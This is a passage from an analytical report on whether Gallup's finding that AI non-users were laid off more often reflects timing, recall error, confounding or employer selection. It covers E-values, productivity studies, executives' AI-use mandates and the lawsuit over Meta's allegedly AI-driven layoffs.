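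Correcting for timing lowers the ratio of non-users' layoff risk to users' layoff risk from about 1.6 to between 1.1 and 1.3. If AI users are rehired slightly faster, that could explain the remaining difference.

### Timing in the technology industry

The threefold gap in technology is harder to check, because Gallup's published figures for the industry cover any use and frequent use, but not monthly use. In those figures, half of technology employees were already frequent users in the second quarter of 2025. According to Kemp, frequent use was still at 50% in August and reached 57% by the end of the year, while any use rose only from 76% to 77%. Since most of the laid-off had lost their jobs within the past year, timing probably matters less in technology than elsewhere.

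It could still matter a good deal. Suppose 23% of technology employees used AI less than monthly at the time of the survey, the lowest figure consistent with Kemp's numbers for late 2025. A lottery would then produce a threefold gap only if about 47% of the laid-off technology workers had been using AI less than monthly when they lost their jobs.

That is probably too many. If less-than-monthly users averaged 30% of the industry's employees over the past year and 60% before that, random layoffs would have produced a share of 36%. The 30% and 60% are fairly generous guesses, and the calculation also assumes that technology layoffs were spread over time like all other layoffs. On these figures, timing would produce a gap of about 1.9 times, and some other cause would have to multiply that by about 1.6 to reach three.

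Faster rehiring could explain the remaining ratio of 1.6 if recruiters of software engineers value AI skills nearly as much in practice as they did in the experiment by Stephany and colleagues. The ratio could also be due to chance, since the sample includes fewer than a hundred laid-off technology workers. But if less-than-monthly use fell more slowly than these guesses assume, timing explains less and the remaining gap is larger. This check therefore weakens the technology result less than the result for the whole workforce, though a ratio of three probably overstates the difference in layoff rates.

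### Gallup's adjustment for time since layoff

Gallup adjusted for time since layoff to address the timing problem. If the adjustment worked, the reconstruction above overstates the role of timing, perhaps by a lot. Gallup has each person's answers, while the reconstruction uses only published averages.

Whether adjusting for time since layoff worked depends on how Gallup handled employed people, who have no layoff date. An analyst cannot just enter zero months for them in a model that predicts who is laid off. Only laid-off people would then have more than zero months, so the model could identify them perfectly from that number alone, and its estimate for AI use would be meaningless.

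Several other methods are possible, and they are not equally good:

- Gallup could have left out people who lost their jobs long ago. Keeping only those laid off within the past year would remove the oldest cases, but a lottery over that year would still have produced about 55% or 56% non-users, compared with 50% among the employed.
- It could have turned the model around, predicting AI use from whether a person was laid off and how long ago. This would estimate the gap for someone who had only just lost a job, and would deal with most of the timing problem if AI use rose at a steady pace.
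- It could have compared each laid-off person with people who were employed at the time of that person's layoff. This is the most direct solution, and Gallup's regular surveys of employees would supply most of the data.

James and Pendell do not say which method they used. Some news reports made the adjustment sound stronger than it was. HR Dive described the pattern as steady regardless of how long people had been laid off, which would mean Gallup had found a similar gap among recent and older layoffs. *AI literacy emerges as new fault line in tech layoffs*, a trade report, lists "tenure" among the factors, but tenure is how long someone has worked for an employer, and Gallup did not adjust for it.

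Even a perfect correction for timing would not correct for rehiring. People who were laid off ten months ago and have since found work are missing from the laid-off group, and comparing those who remain with employees from ten months ago does not fix that. Looking only at layoffs from the past two or three months would largely solve both problems, since fewer people would have found new jobs and AI use would have changed little. But it would also shrink the sample to perhaps 200 laid-off people, including fewer than 30 in technology.

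A better survey would also ask employed people whether they had been laid off in the past year and how often they had used AI in the job they lost. Gallup could then estimate layoff rates directly and see whether AI users returned to work sooner.

### Remembering AI use in a lost job

Laid-off people have to recall how often they used AI at work, while employed people can describe what they do now. Someone who used a chatbot every week for the last four months of a five-year job could reasonably answer "a few times a week", thinking of the end, or "a few times a year", thinking of the whole period. An employee with the same history would more naturally answer for the present. Laid-off people could therefore appear to have used AI less than they did.

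People may also fail to notice AI built into ordinary office software. Anton Dahbura, an AI expert at Johns Hopkins University, told WCBM that Gallup's surveys probably understate AI use for this reason. That would affect both groups, but perhaps not equally, since an employee in 2026 hears more about AI features than someone who left an office job in 2024 did.

Errors can also hide part of a real gap. A person who learned to use AI while looking for work might remember starting earlier, or might exaggerate past use because employers now ask for it.

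Nobody has published a check of these answers against records of what laid-off people did, so the size of the error is unknown. Even a small error could matter, because the 2 to 6 percentage points that timing leaves unexplained in the whole workforce amount to between 13 and 40 of the 660 laid-off people. A laid-off person who remembers using AI once a year counts as a non-user, while one who remembers using it a few times a year counts as a user.

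## How users and non-users differ in other ways

Even if Gallup had recorded every layoff on the day it happened, along with each worker's AI use that week, non-users could still have lost their jobs more often for reasons other than not using AI. Statisticians call this problem confounding. A confounder affects both AI use and the chance of a layoff, so the two can be correlated even when neither causes the other.

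In the technology industry, users and non-users probably differ in occupation. For example, a hypothetical software company has 600 engineers and 400 customer support workers. It buys AI tools for the engineers, and 90% of them use AI at least monthly. It buys none for the support workers, though 30% of them use a free chatbot at least monthly. A year later, the company moves much of its support work abroad and lays off 20% of the support workers and 5% of the engineers, without considering who uses AI.

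Of the 660 people who use AI at least monthly, 51 (7.7%) lose their jobs. Of the 340 who use it less often, 59 (17.4%) do. The less frequent users are 2.2 times as likely to lose their jobs, but a support worker who started using AI would be no safer.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. If the company had cut mostly engineers, AI users would have looked worse off, even if using AI made each of them slightly less likely to be laid off.

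### Who uses AI at work

AI use rises with pay and rank, and it varies widely with the type of work. In the table below, the figures by seniority come from Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, and those for remote-capable jobs (jobs that people could reasonably do from home) come from Kemp. The rest come from Makridis (2026), *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, a study of more than 30,000 employees in Gallup's panel.

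| Groups compared | Frequent AI users | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders / managers / individual contributors | 51% / 36% / 26% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Remote-capable jobs / other jobs | 40% / 17% | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Household income of $180,000 or more / under $48,000 | 46% / 19% | First quarter of 2026 |
| Computer and mathematical occupations / office and administrative occupations | 57% / low 20s | First quarter of 2026 |
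| Technology industry / hospitality, travel and food | 60% / 15% | First quarter of 2026 |

Other pollsters find similar divisions. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), based on a survey run with the polling firm Ipsos, reports that 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers use AI at least monthly.

AI users also tend to have better jobs. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), which covers more than 17,000 workers, defines a quality job by its pay and benefits, culture and safety, chances to grow, say in decisions, and working hours. Among people who use AI at least weekly, 52% have a quality job, compared with 32% of those who never use it. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, describes AI users as more likely to "already hold" such jobs, which suggests the good job often came before the AI use.

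The definition of a quality job includes stable employment, so AI users are more likely to have jobs that Gallup counts as more secure. However, the study does not report how much of the 20-point difference comes from stability and how much from other factors, such as pay or respect.

### Factors missing from Gallup's list

Industry was an important factor to include in Gallup's adjustments, given the last row of the table. But Gallup left out several other factors that could raise or lower the result.

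Differences in occupation within an industry could widen or narrow the layoff gap between AI users and non-users. The gap would overstate any protection from AI use if technology companies mainly laid off recruiters, office staff and support workers, and understate it if they mainly laid off programmers. James and Pendell found technical and professional workers equally common among the laid-off and the employed, which makes a large effect from occupation less likely in the workforce as a whole. They give no such figure for the technology industry, and "technical and professional" is broad enough to include both engineers and accountants.

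Differences in occupation seem most likely to exaggerate the benefit of using AI among clerical workers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared how much workers use AI with "exposure scores", which predict how much AI could affect each occupation's tasks. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than those scores predicted, perhaps because they have modest technology skills or face rules about data privacy. If an employer automated clerical work, it would lay off people who happen to use little AI, but they would lose their jobs because of the automation, and using a chatbot more often might not have prevented that.

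Seniority probably matters less than the table suggests. Leaders are about twice as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently, so if companies protected senior staff, the layoff gap between users and non-users would overstate the benefit of using AI. But managers made up about the same share of laid-off workers as of the workforce, so they do not seem to have been safer than others. James and Pendell give no separate figure for leaders.

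There is even less evidence on tenure. A company that lays off its newest employees first might lose many keen AI users, which would hide a benefit of using AI. A company that cuts long-serving employees because they cost more might lose people whose settled habits make them less likely to use AI, which would exaggerate the benefit. Gallup's adjustment for age should account for some of this. Age is only modestly linked to AI use. In Makridis's data, a worker who is 20 years older is about 4 percentage points less likely to be a frequent user, with other characteristics held fixed. Gallup asks employees about tenure, but Makridis uses the answers only in secondary checks because so many are missing.

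Remote work probably hides part of any benefit. People in remote-capable jobs, whether at home, on site or both, were 80% of the laid-off and 70% of the employed. According to Kemp, 34% of people in such jobs were non-users in late 2025, compared with 68% of people in other jobs. The mix of jobs alone should therefore have made the share of non-users about 3 points lower among the laid-off than among the employed, when in fact it was 12 points higher. (The 3 points are a reconstruction, and they overlap with the similar correction for technology, where many people work remotely.)

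Employer size probably works in the same direction. Very large employers are among the most likely to adopt AI, as Kemp notes, and employees of AI-adopting organisations more often report staff cuts. An employer's financial health could have the opposite effect. A company running out of money may cancel its software subscriptions before it lays off staff, and its former employees would then report little AI use.

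The most serious omission is past performance. Leaving it out could exaggerate how much using AI protects workers from layoffs in almost any company, because people who do their jobs well may be quicker to try new tools, and managers usually want to keep them. Makridis warns that people who adopt AI may also be more ambitious, be more open to change or do more complex work.

One result in that study suggests how much such differences between people can matter. Makridis examined whether a clear AI strategy strengthens the link between frequent AI use and engagement, a measure of how involved people are in their work. Across workers, it did so by 0.213 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). When Makridis compared the same workers with themselves at different times, the figure was 0.064, 70% lower. Part of the drop may come from errors in people's answers,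 which distort comparisons over time more, and the result concerns engagement rather than job security. Still, a survey like the one on layoffs compares different people on a single date, so it cannot account for such differences by comparing workers with themselves.

Finally, a worker may not use AI because the employer has not provided it or explained what it is for. Makridis found that employees who say their organisation has a clear AI strategy are about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than similar employees who don't say so. A company might roll out AI first in the departments it plans to expand, in which case AI users would be less likely to be laid off because of where they work. It is less clear whether jobs are safer at companies that adopt AI than at those that don't, since adopters also report more staff cuts.

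### Why people with access do not use AI

Only 16% of non-users told Gallup that lack of access was their main reason for not using AI. Even where employers provide AI tools, only 46% of individual contributors are frequent users, compared with 67% of leaders, according to Kemp in *AI in the Workplace*. Occupation also leaves much of the difference in use unexplained. Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people doing very similar work often make different choices.

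Kemp reports the reasons given by people whose employers provide AI:

| Reason for not using AI, or not using it more | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerns about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Workers' reasons for not using AI have different implications for the layoff gap. Someone who believes AI cannot help may be right about their job, in which case the gap reflects the kind of work employers were cutting. Someone who prefers to keep working the same way may also resist other changes, which could make them more likely to be laid off in a reorganisation. An ethical objection is weak evidence of how good a person is at the job.

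The last two rows show the largest differences between non-users and infrequent users. Gallup's layoff figures show the same divide, with non-users more likely to be laid off than either infrequent or frequent users. This fits the idea that many non-users have jobs where AI is of little use, though it does not explain the non-users who object to AI on ethical grounds.

Gallup could help explain the layoff gap by asking laid-off people the same question. If using AI protects workers, skilled programmers who refuse it on principle should lose their jobs more often than similar programmers who use it. If the gap comes from the type of job, it should mostly disappear when AI users are compared with people who could have used AI but chose not to.

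### When a coming layoff reduces AI use

The link might also reflect reverse causation, in which a layoff, or the expectation of one, reduces AI use. A team that knows it will close in June has little reason to learn a new tool in April, and its manager has little reason to ask for licences or training. Its members could truthfully report that they hardly used AI, and their low use would look like a cause of the layoff even though it resulted from the decision to close the team.

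Workers' AI use can fall as well as rise. In Makridis's data, 17.5% of infrequent users and 7.1% of frequent users had become non-users by the following survey. The study does not report how many of these workers were on shrinking teams.

Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent AI users are more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think technology is very likely to eliminate their jobs within five years. This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if the threat of losing a job simply put people off AI. Some frequent users may have taken up AI because they were worried, and others may have become worried by watching it do their work. If the first group was right to worry, their presence raises the layoff risk of AI users as a whole and hides part of any protection that using AI gives against layoffs.

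Research by ADP Research, part of a payroll company, seems to contradict this. It found that the more often people used AI, the more likely they were to say confidently that their jobs were safe. Both results could be right. In most of Gallup's surveys, only 3% to 4% of all workers thought they were very likely to lose their job to technology, so even at double that rate, many frequent users could still be confident. Fear also discourages some people from using AI. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, a report for the news site Semafor, lists fear of being replaced among the reasons non-users gave Gallup.

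This evidence is not conclusive, because a general fear of technology over five years is different from knowing that one's own team will close next quarter. A better test would compare the AI use that people reported while still employed with whether they later lost a job. Gallup could do this because it surveys many of the same people repeatedly, and more than 60% of the workers in Makridis's sample answered at least twice. If low use a year before a layoff predicted it about as well as low use just before it, reverse causation would be a much less likely explanation. This test would also avoid relying on people's memories of a lost job, though it might leave few layoffs to study.

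### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers cannot adjust for a factor that a survey did not measure, but they can calculate how strong that factor would need to be to explain the result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure of this, the E-value, in 2017.

Suppose a hidden confounder is *a* times as common among people who use little AI as among those who use more, and that it multiplies the risk of a layoff by *b*. The largest ratio it could produce, if AI use had no effect at all, is:

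ab / (a + b − 1)

In the invented software company, support workers are 82% of the less-than-monthly users and 18% of the others, so *a* is about 4.5. Their layoff risk is four times that of engineers, so *b* is 4. The formula gives a maximum ratio of 2.4, and the actual ratio was 2.2.

The E-value is the strength required if *a* and *b* are equal. Replacing both with E, setting the formula equal to the observed risk ratio RR, and solving for E gives:

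E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

To explain the threefold gap in technology on its own, a hidden confounder would have to be about 5.4 (3 + √6) times as common among less-than-monthly users and also multiply layoff risk by about 5.4. If its link to either AI use or layoff risk were weaker, its link to the other would have to be stronger. For example, a factor that multiplied layoff risk by four would have to be nine times as common among less-than-monthly users.

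All the ratios in the next table except the published 3 are reconstructions from earlier sections.

| Comparison | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, as published | 3 | 5.4 |
| Technology, low end of the wider 95% interval | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Technology, after a rough correction for timing | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Whole workforce | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Whole workforce, after a rough correction for timing | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.4 to 1.9 |

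An E-value of 5.4 is high for a workplace survey. Job quality, for example, falls far below it. Of people who never use AI, 68% lack a quality job, compared with 48% of those who use it at least weekly, so lacking one is only 1.4 times as common among never-users. Even if every layoff fell on people without quality jobs, this difference could not produce a layoff ratio above 1.4. If they had twice the layoff risk of others, the ratio would be about 1.1. Job quality alone therefore cannot explain a ratio of 3, but it could explain much of what remains in the whole workforce after the correction for timing.

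But a high E-value does not make a causal effect likely. It measures how strong a confounder would need to be, but not whether one that strong exists. In a technology company, the difference between an engineering department with AI tools and a support department without them could be very large, as in the invented example. Several weaker confounders can also add up. Two unrelated ones would each need a strength of only about 2.9 to produce a ratio of 3 together.

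The E-value also does not account for other problems with the comparison, such as sampling error, faulty memories, faster rehiring of AI users or the rise in AI use over time. It measures the strength needed from factors that the analyst has not already adjusted for. It is unclear whether Gallup adjusted the threefold ratio for age and education. If it did not, those two factors could account for part of the required 5.4.

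### Whether AI users get more done

There is also a good case that AI use itself protects some workers. The pattern held after Gallup adjusted for other factors, including education, which is fairly strongly linked with AI use. Leaving out some factors, such as remote work, probably hid part of a benefit. One plausible reason for a benefit is that frequent users may get more done than their colleagues, as Gallup's Jim Harter told Bloomberg, according to The Spokesman-Review. Harter said employers may also be watching how often people use AI, but he considered output the better thing to judge.

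Many workers say AI saves them time. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, found that 45% of workers used AI at least monthly, the cutoff Gallup also uses in its technology comparison. A third of all workers, or nearly three-quarters of those monthly users, said AI saved them an hour or more a week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about a third of recent users finished tasks one to two hours faster.

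Gallup finds that people who use AI for more purposes report greater benefits. Of those who use it for one or two purposes, 45% say it has improved their productivity, compared with 90% of those who use it for seven or more. Kemp cautions that this may be partly because people who find AI valuable look for more uses, and because some jobs offer more of them.

All these figures are workers' own estimates, and workers may save time without producing more. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Experiments provide firmer evidence because researchers can measure the work. Makridis cites several in which generative AI improved the speed and quality of work, although none followed workers through a round of layoffs.

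Across the whole workforce, frequent AI users had about the same laid-off share as infrequent users, although they should have been safer if higher output protects people. Lazer and colleagues' results suggest one possible reason. Only 9% of workers said that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Gallup's frequent users were 28% of employees, so they must have included many people who gained only a little. If those who gained the most were safer, that advantage could easily disappear in the average for all frequent users.

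The benefits also depend on the job. According to Kemp, AI users in service and office support roles are more likely than others to report little or no improvement in productivity, or a decline. An engineer who saves a day a week with AI may be harder to replace, but the same tool might do almost nothing for a support worker. To separate the effect of AI use from that of occupation, Gallup would have to compare people who do the same job, and with about 86 laid-off technology workers, it would have very few in each job.

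## Whether employers choose whom to lay off by AI use

The most direct explanation for Gallup's finding is that employers check how much their staff use AI and lay off the people who use it least. Jim Harter suggested part of this explanation.

An employer that tracks workers' AI use may do nothing with the information. It could also count AI use in performance reviews, dismiss people who refuse to adopt AI, or use the data to choose whom to cut in a mass layoff. Executives have publicly described tracking, reviews and dismissals of this kind. The main public evidence that employers use the data in mass layoffs is a lawsuit against Meta, which denies the claim.

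### Tracking AI use and counting it in reviews

A company that pays for AI tools can usually see who logs in and how often. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Accenture, a consulting company, had begun recording some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. Accenture had also told senior staff that promotion to leadership roles would require regular use. Log-in counts can therefore affect who is promoted, though missing a promotion is not the same as being laid off.

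Some employers instead count tokens, a measure of how much text an employee sends to and receives from AI models. Gallup asked how often people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot three short questions every day is a frequent user by Gallup's definition, but may use fewer tokens than a programmer who gives an AI agent a large task once a month. People who never use AI rank last on both measures, but the order of everyone else can differ a lot.

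It is less clear how many employers rank their staff by such counts. Salesforce, a business software company, denies having company-wide leaderboards of AI use, though this does not rule out rankings within individual teams.

Several technology companies began to include AI use in performance reviews in 2025. In April, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that using AI was now a baseline expectation and that Shopify would add questions about it to performance and peer reviews. In June, Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers in an email that using AI was "no longer optional" and that they should consider it when judging an employee's performance.

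Liuson's email was one executive's instruction to managers and does not show that Microsoft scored every employee on AI use. Microsoft announced about 9,000 job cuts the following month, but there seems to be no public evidence that AI use affected whom it laid off.

Many employers use performance ratings to decide whom to lay off. If AI use counts toward those ratings, it can affect a layoff even if nobody looks at usage figures when drawing up the list. If it is a small part of the rating, it will make no difference to most people, but it could decide the outcome for someone close to the cut-off. The employer could still truthfully say that AI use was not one of its layoff criteria.

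### Dismissals for not adopting AI

The clearest case of people losing their jobs for not adopting AI is at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described the firings on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025. After Coinbase bought two AI coding tools, Armstrong told its engineers to set them up by the end of the week or explain at a Saturday meeting why they had not. Some who came had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, but Armstrong fired others who did not.

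Armstrong did not say how many people were fired, and acknowledged that some staff disliked the approach. The engineers only had to set up the tools, not use them every day, so the firings look more like punishment for ignoring an instruction than a judgment about how much AI a good engineer uses.

IgniteTech, a much smaller software company, went further. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, told Fortune in August 2025 that he had replaced nearly 80% of the staff, mostly in 2023 and early 2024, after many of them resisted his plan to rebuild the company around AI. Vaughan had paid for training and reserved Mondays for AI projects. He found that technical employees resisted the most. He stood by the decision but said he did not recommend it to other companies.

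Accenture is often mentioned alongside these two, but it decided whom to let go by whether their skills matched future work. In September 2025 its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors that the company was "exiting" people whom it could not realistically retrain for the skills it needed. A consultant who used a chatbot every day could still have been among them.

The job losses at Coinbase, and probably many of those at IgniteTech, were dismissals rather than layoffs in the usual sense, because the employers wanted to replace people, not reduce staff numbers. Some people fired for not using AI might still have told Gallup they were laid off, because that sounds gentler, and they would have counted towards the gap.

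### The lawsuit against Meta

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its global workforce, while investing more in AI. It notified the affected workers on 20 May. On 13 July, 26 of them, identified only as Does 1 to 26, sued the company in a federal court in California. They include engineers, managers, researchers and designers. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication that carried Reuters' report, describes the case as apparently the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

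They allege that Meta used several internal AI systems to score and rank employees and to select people for the layoff list. As Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, summarises the complaint, these included:

- Metamate, an AI assistant for Meta's staff
- "second brain" agents, which employees had trained on their own messages and documents
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and email
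- dashboards of token usage
- performance reviews carried out with the help of AI.

Most of these would be ways of using AI to judge people, but the dashboards would judge people by how much they used AI. That practice could help explain Gallup's finding. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the dashboards sorted employees into categories such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled". The plaintiffs also allege that Meta based performance reviews partly on AI adoption, and that AI use therefore affected the layoffs both directly and through ratings.

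The legal claims concern leave and disability. The plaintiffs argue that their AI adoption and productivity scores fell because Meta counted their time away. All 26 plaintiffs had taken or sought protected leave, or had asked for changes at work because of a disability, in the two years before the layoffs. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000 layoffs* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that eight women had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men had taken parental leave. One plaintiff says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would put him on the list.

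According to ITPro's *Meta used a 'constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems' to target workers*, one woman was on approved leave when Meta laid her off, two days before she gave birth. But individual accounts like this cannot establish that Meta selected people on leave more often than others, and the 26 people who joined a lawsuit about leave are not a representative sample of everyone Meta laid off. If one in ten of Meta's employees had taken protected leave, and Meta had ignored leave completely, about 800 of the 8,000 people laid off would still have taken it, and some would have lost their jobs at terrible moments.

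A fair test would compare the layoff rate among leave-takers with the rate among other employees at the same level in the same teams. Testing whether AI use mattered would also require each person's usage figures and ratings, which Meta has but the plaintiffs do not.

### Meta's account

Meta replies that people made the decisions. Its fullest explanation is a sworn declaration of 23 July by Linh Doan, a human resources director, which CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* describes. Doan states that business leaders applied one or more criteria from a list that Meta had fixed before it considered any individual. The criteria were job level, past performance, latest performance rating, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills, and management structure (how many people a manager supervises, and how far an employee is from Mark Zuckerberg in the hierarchy).

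Doan denies that token usage, AI adoption figures or data from the "second brain" agents were among the criteria. She also states that AI did not select anyone or help with the selection, and did not calculate performance scores or rank employees. She says Meta did not launch the activity-monitoring tool named in the complaint until 22 April, when selection was already well under way, and that neither HR nor business leaders could see its data. She adds that decision-makers could not see who had taken leave.

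The declaration also explains why Meta chose four plaintiffs who hold work visas that it sponsors.

| Plaintiff | Job | Meta's reason | Leave or health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe 4 | Scientist | Job level, then weaker past performance than the people kept | On parental leave when notified |
| Doe 9 | Designer | Lacked specialised experience that the business had come to need | Had an approved accommodation |
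| Doe 15 | Engineer | A rating that Meta treats as below expectations | Health condition and leave request came after the rating, according to Meta |
| Doe 26 | Scientist | Job level, then past performance | Notified less than two weeks after returning from parental leave |

Doan adds that 13 people in Doe 4's group who were on leave, or had recently taken it, kept their jobs. This is weak evidence without the size of the group and the number of leave-takers Meta cut from it. If Meta had laid off one in ten employees, most leave-takers could have kept their jobs even if leave had doubled their risk.

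Three of the four explanations depend on performance, so it matters whether AI use affected the ratings. CXM points out that Doan's declaration does not address this. She said that AI did not calculate performance scores, but a manager could still have marked someone down for rarely using AI. The plaintiffs allege that a Meta programme called Checkpoint had made AI adoption a core measure of employees' work.

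Meta seems to have denied this elsewhere. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you…*, a Reuters analysis, that the company denied treating AI use as a basis for choosing whom to lay off or for reviewing performance. Meta made the denial in court filings and statements the week before Doan's second declaration.

In November 2025 Business Insider reported that Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, had told staff in a memo that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in 2026. She said individual usage figures would not count in reviews for 2025, although Meta would reward people who had achieved exceptional results with AI. If managers followed this policy, the year-end 2025 rating that Meta cites for Doe 4 did not include a token count. It could still have reflected AI use indirectly, since colleagues who achieved more with AI might have received better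 ratings.

### Judge Orrick's order and what followed

The plaintiffs had signed agreements to take disputes with Meta to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. The agreements let them ask a court for temporary help in the meantime, so they asked Judge William Orrick for a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that would have kept them employed after 22 July, when their jobs began to end.

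Orrick refused the request on 17 July. In such cases, judges weigh how likely the plaintiffs are to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm, which side the decision would hurt more, and the public interest. On the plaintiffs' chances of winning, Orrick found "serious questions going to the merits". Sellers reports that they did not show a likelihood of success, which is a higher standard. The two sides' sworn statements conflicted sharply, and nobody had yet tested Meta's.

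The plaintiffs' lawyers cited the phrase in support of their case, but Orrick did not find that Meta had used AI to choose people. He wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". According to Wiessner, Orrick considered himself bound to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it. He could refuse an emergency order on that basis without confirming that Meta's account was true. Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*, quotes Orrick's statement that discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides, "will be necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants".

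Most of the decision depended on whether the harm could be repaired. The plaintiffs listed five kinds of harm, according to *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. Orrick decided that an arbitrator could later compensate them for four, which were the loss of health insurance, leave, unvested shares and the job itself. He thought the fifth, harm to immigration status, was probably irreparable. The four visa holders would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain why it had chosen them, which led to Doan's declaration of 23 July.

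The most recent reported step in court was a 24 August hearing on a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have preserved the plaintiffs' jobs and benefits during arbitration. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick told the plaintiffs they were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win. He thought arbitration was the better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of Meta's layoff decisions.

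An audit could answer the question about AI use much better than the public filings do. But arbitration is confidential, so other employees and researchers might never see the result. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer who is not reported to be involved in the case, told Black that he expected it to end in confidential agreements with little value as precedent. Christine Webber, who represents workers in other cases, told Wiessner that even someone who proved in arbitration that a system was discriminatory could not share the evidence with colleagues.

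The small number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how often employers choose whom to lay off by AI use, because workers rarely know how their employer drew up a layoff list and most people at large companies have signed arbitration agreements. Companies could be doing this without any public case resulting, but the absence of cases is not evidence that they are.

### How a usage count can disadvantage some workers

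Whatever Meta did, an employer that judges workers by their total AI use can penalise them for being away. Suppose two engineers each use a million tokens a week when they are at work. Over 26 weeks, one works throughout and the other takes 12 weeks of parental leave. Their totals are 26 million and 14 million tokens, so the second appears to use AI 46% less. Dividing each total by the number of weeks worked removes the difference. A dashboard that covers only the past month would be worse, because it would show someone who was on leave all month as a non-user.

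*When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Hart, describes one plaintiff's claim about Meta's system. She alleges that her AI adoption score fell after her leave because the system counted her time away as a gap in use instead of excluding it.

The federal Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible workers up to 12 weeks of protected leave a year for reasons such as a new child or serious illness. Employers may not use this leave as a "negative factor" in employment decisions, including layoffs, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*. If an employer lays off the engineer in the example because of her lower total, the leave has arguably counted against her, even if nobody involved knew she had taken it.

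The other rule concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a practice looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others and isn't necessary for the job. The plaintiffs argue that treating absence as poor performance hurts women more than men, because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. President Trump's administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but Ortutay and Olson note that workers can still bring them and that several states have their own bans. Since October 2025, California rules have applied to automated systems that help make employment decisions.

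Disability is harder to correct for than leave. If someone uses fewer tokens because they work shorter hours for health reasons, an employer can adjust by measuring use per hour. But an AI tool may also work badly with a blind programmer's screen reader, and adjusting for hours would not account for this. People returning from long leave have a similar problem if their colleagues learned new tools while they were away.

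The risk for older workers is smaller, at least on Gallup's data. Suppose 30% of a younger group and 26% of an older group are frequent users, in line with the gap Makridis found for a 20-year age difference. If a company chose whom to lay off at random from the 70% and 74% who are not frequent users, the older group would be only about 6% more likely to be laid off. The difference could be much larger in a company where older staff mostly have jobs that involve little AI.

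Job applicants aged 40 and over are suing Workday, which sells personnel software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against them. Workday denies this. The case concerns software that assesses applicants, not how often they use AI. Employers accused of disparate impact by age can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, so a company would probably argue that skill with AI is part of the job.

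That argument is stronger for some measures than for others. A programmer's ability to complete work with AI tools is relevant to a programming job, but long prompts and wasteful use also raise a token count. Having a manager approve the final list may not avoid the problem. Holland & Hart warns that such a review adds little if the manager accepts a ranking without knowing how the company produced it or whether it allowed for absences.

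These problems could also affect Gallup's survey. Illness or caring for a child could reduce how much a person uses AI and, lawfully or not, increase their chance of losing their job. Gallup does not list health or leave among its adjustments. The effect is probably small, because Gallup asked how often people used AI in their role, and many would describe a normal working week.

### How much of Gallup's gap selection could explain

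The Meta layoffs cannot have contributed to Gallup's result, because Gallup ran its survey in February 2026 and Meta notified people in May. Most of the job losses at IgniteTech happened about two years or more before the survey, and only about a tenth of the layoffs Gallup recorded were that old. Coinbase's dismissals fall within the right period but seem to have involved few people. The review policies at Shopify and Microsoft date from spring 2025, so they could have influenced layoffs later that year.

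It is possible to estimate how common selection by AI use would have to be to produce the whole gap. Suppose employers chose a share *s* of laid-off people only because they used AI little, and chose everyone else by lottery. If *p* is the share of low users that a lottery would select, then:

share of low users among the laid-off = s + (1 − s) × p

Solving this for *s* gives the values in the next table. "Low users" are less-than-monthly users in technology and non-users in the whole workforce. Every number except Gallup's 62% and 50% comes from or builds on the earlier reconstructions, including the corrections for timing.

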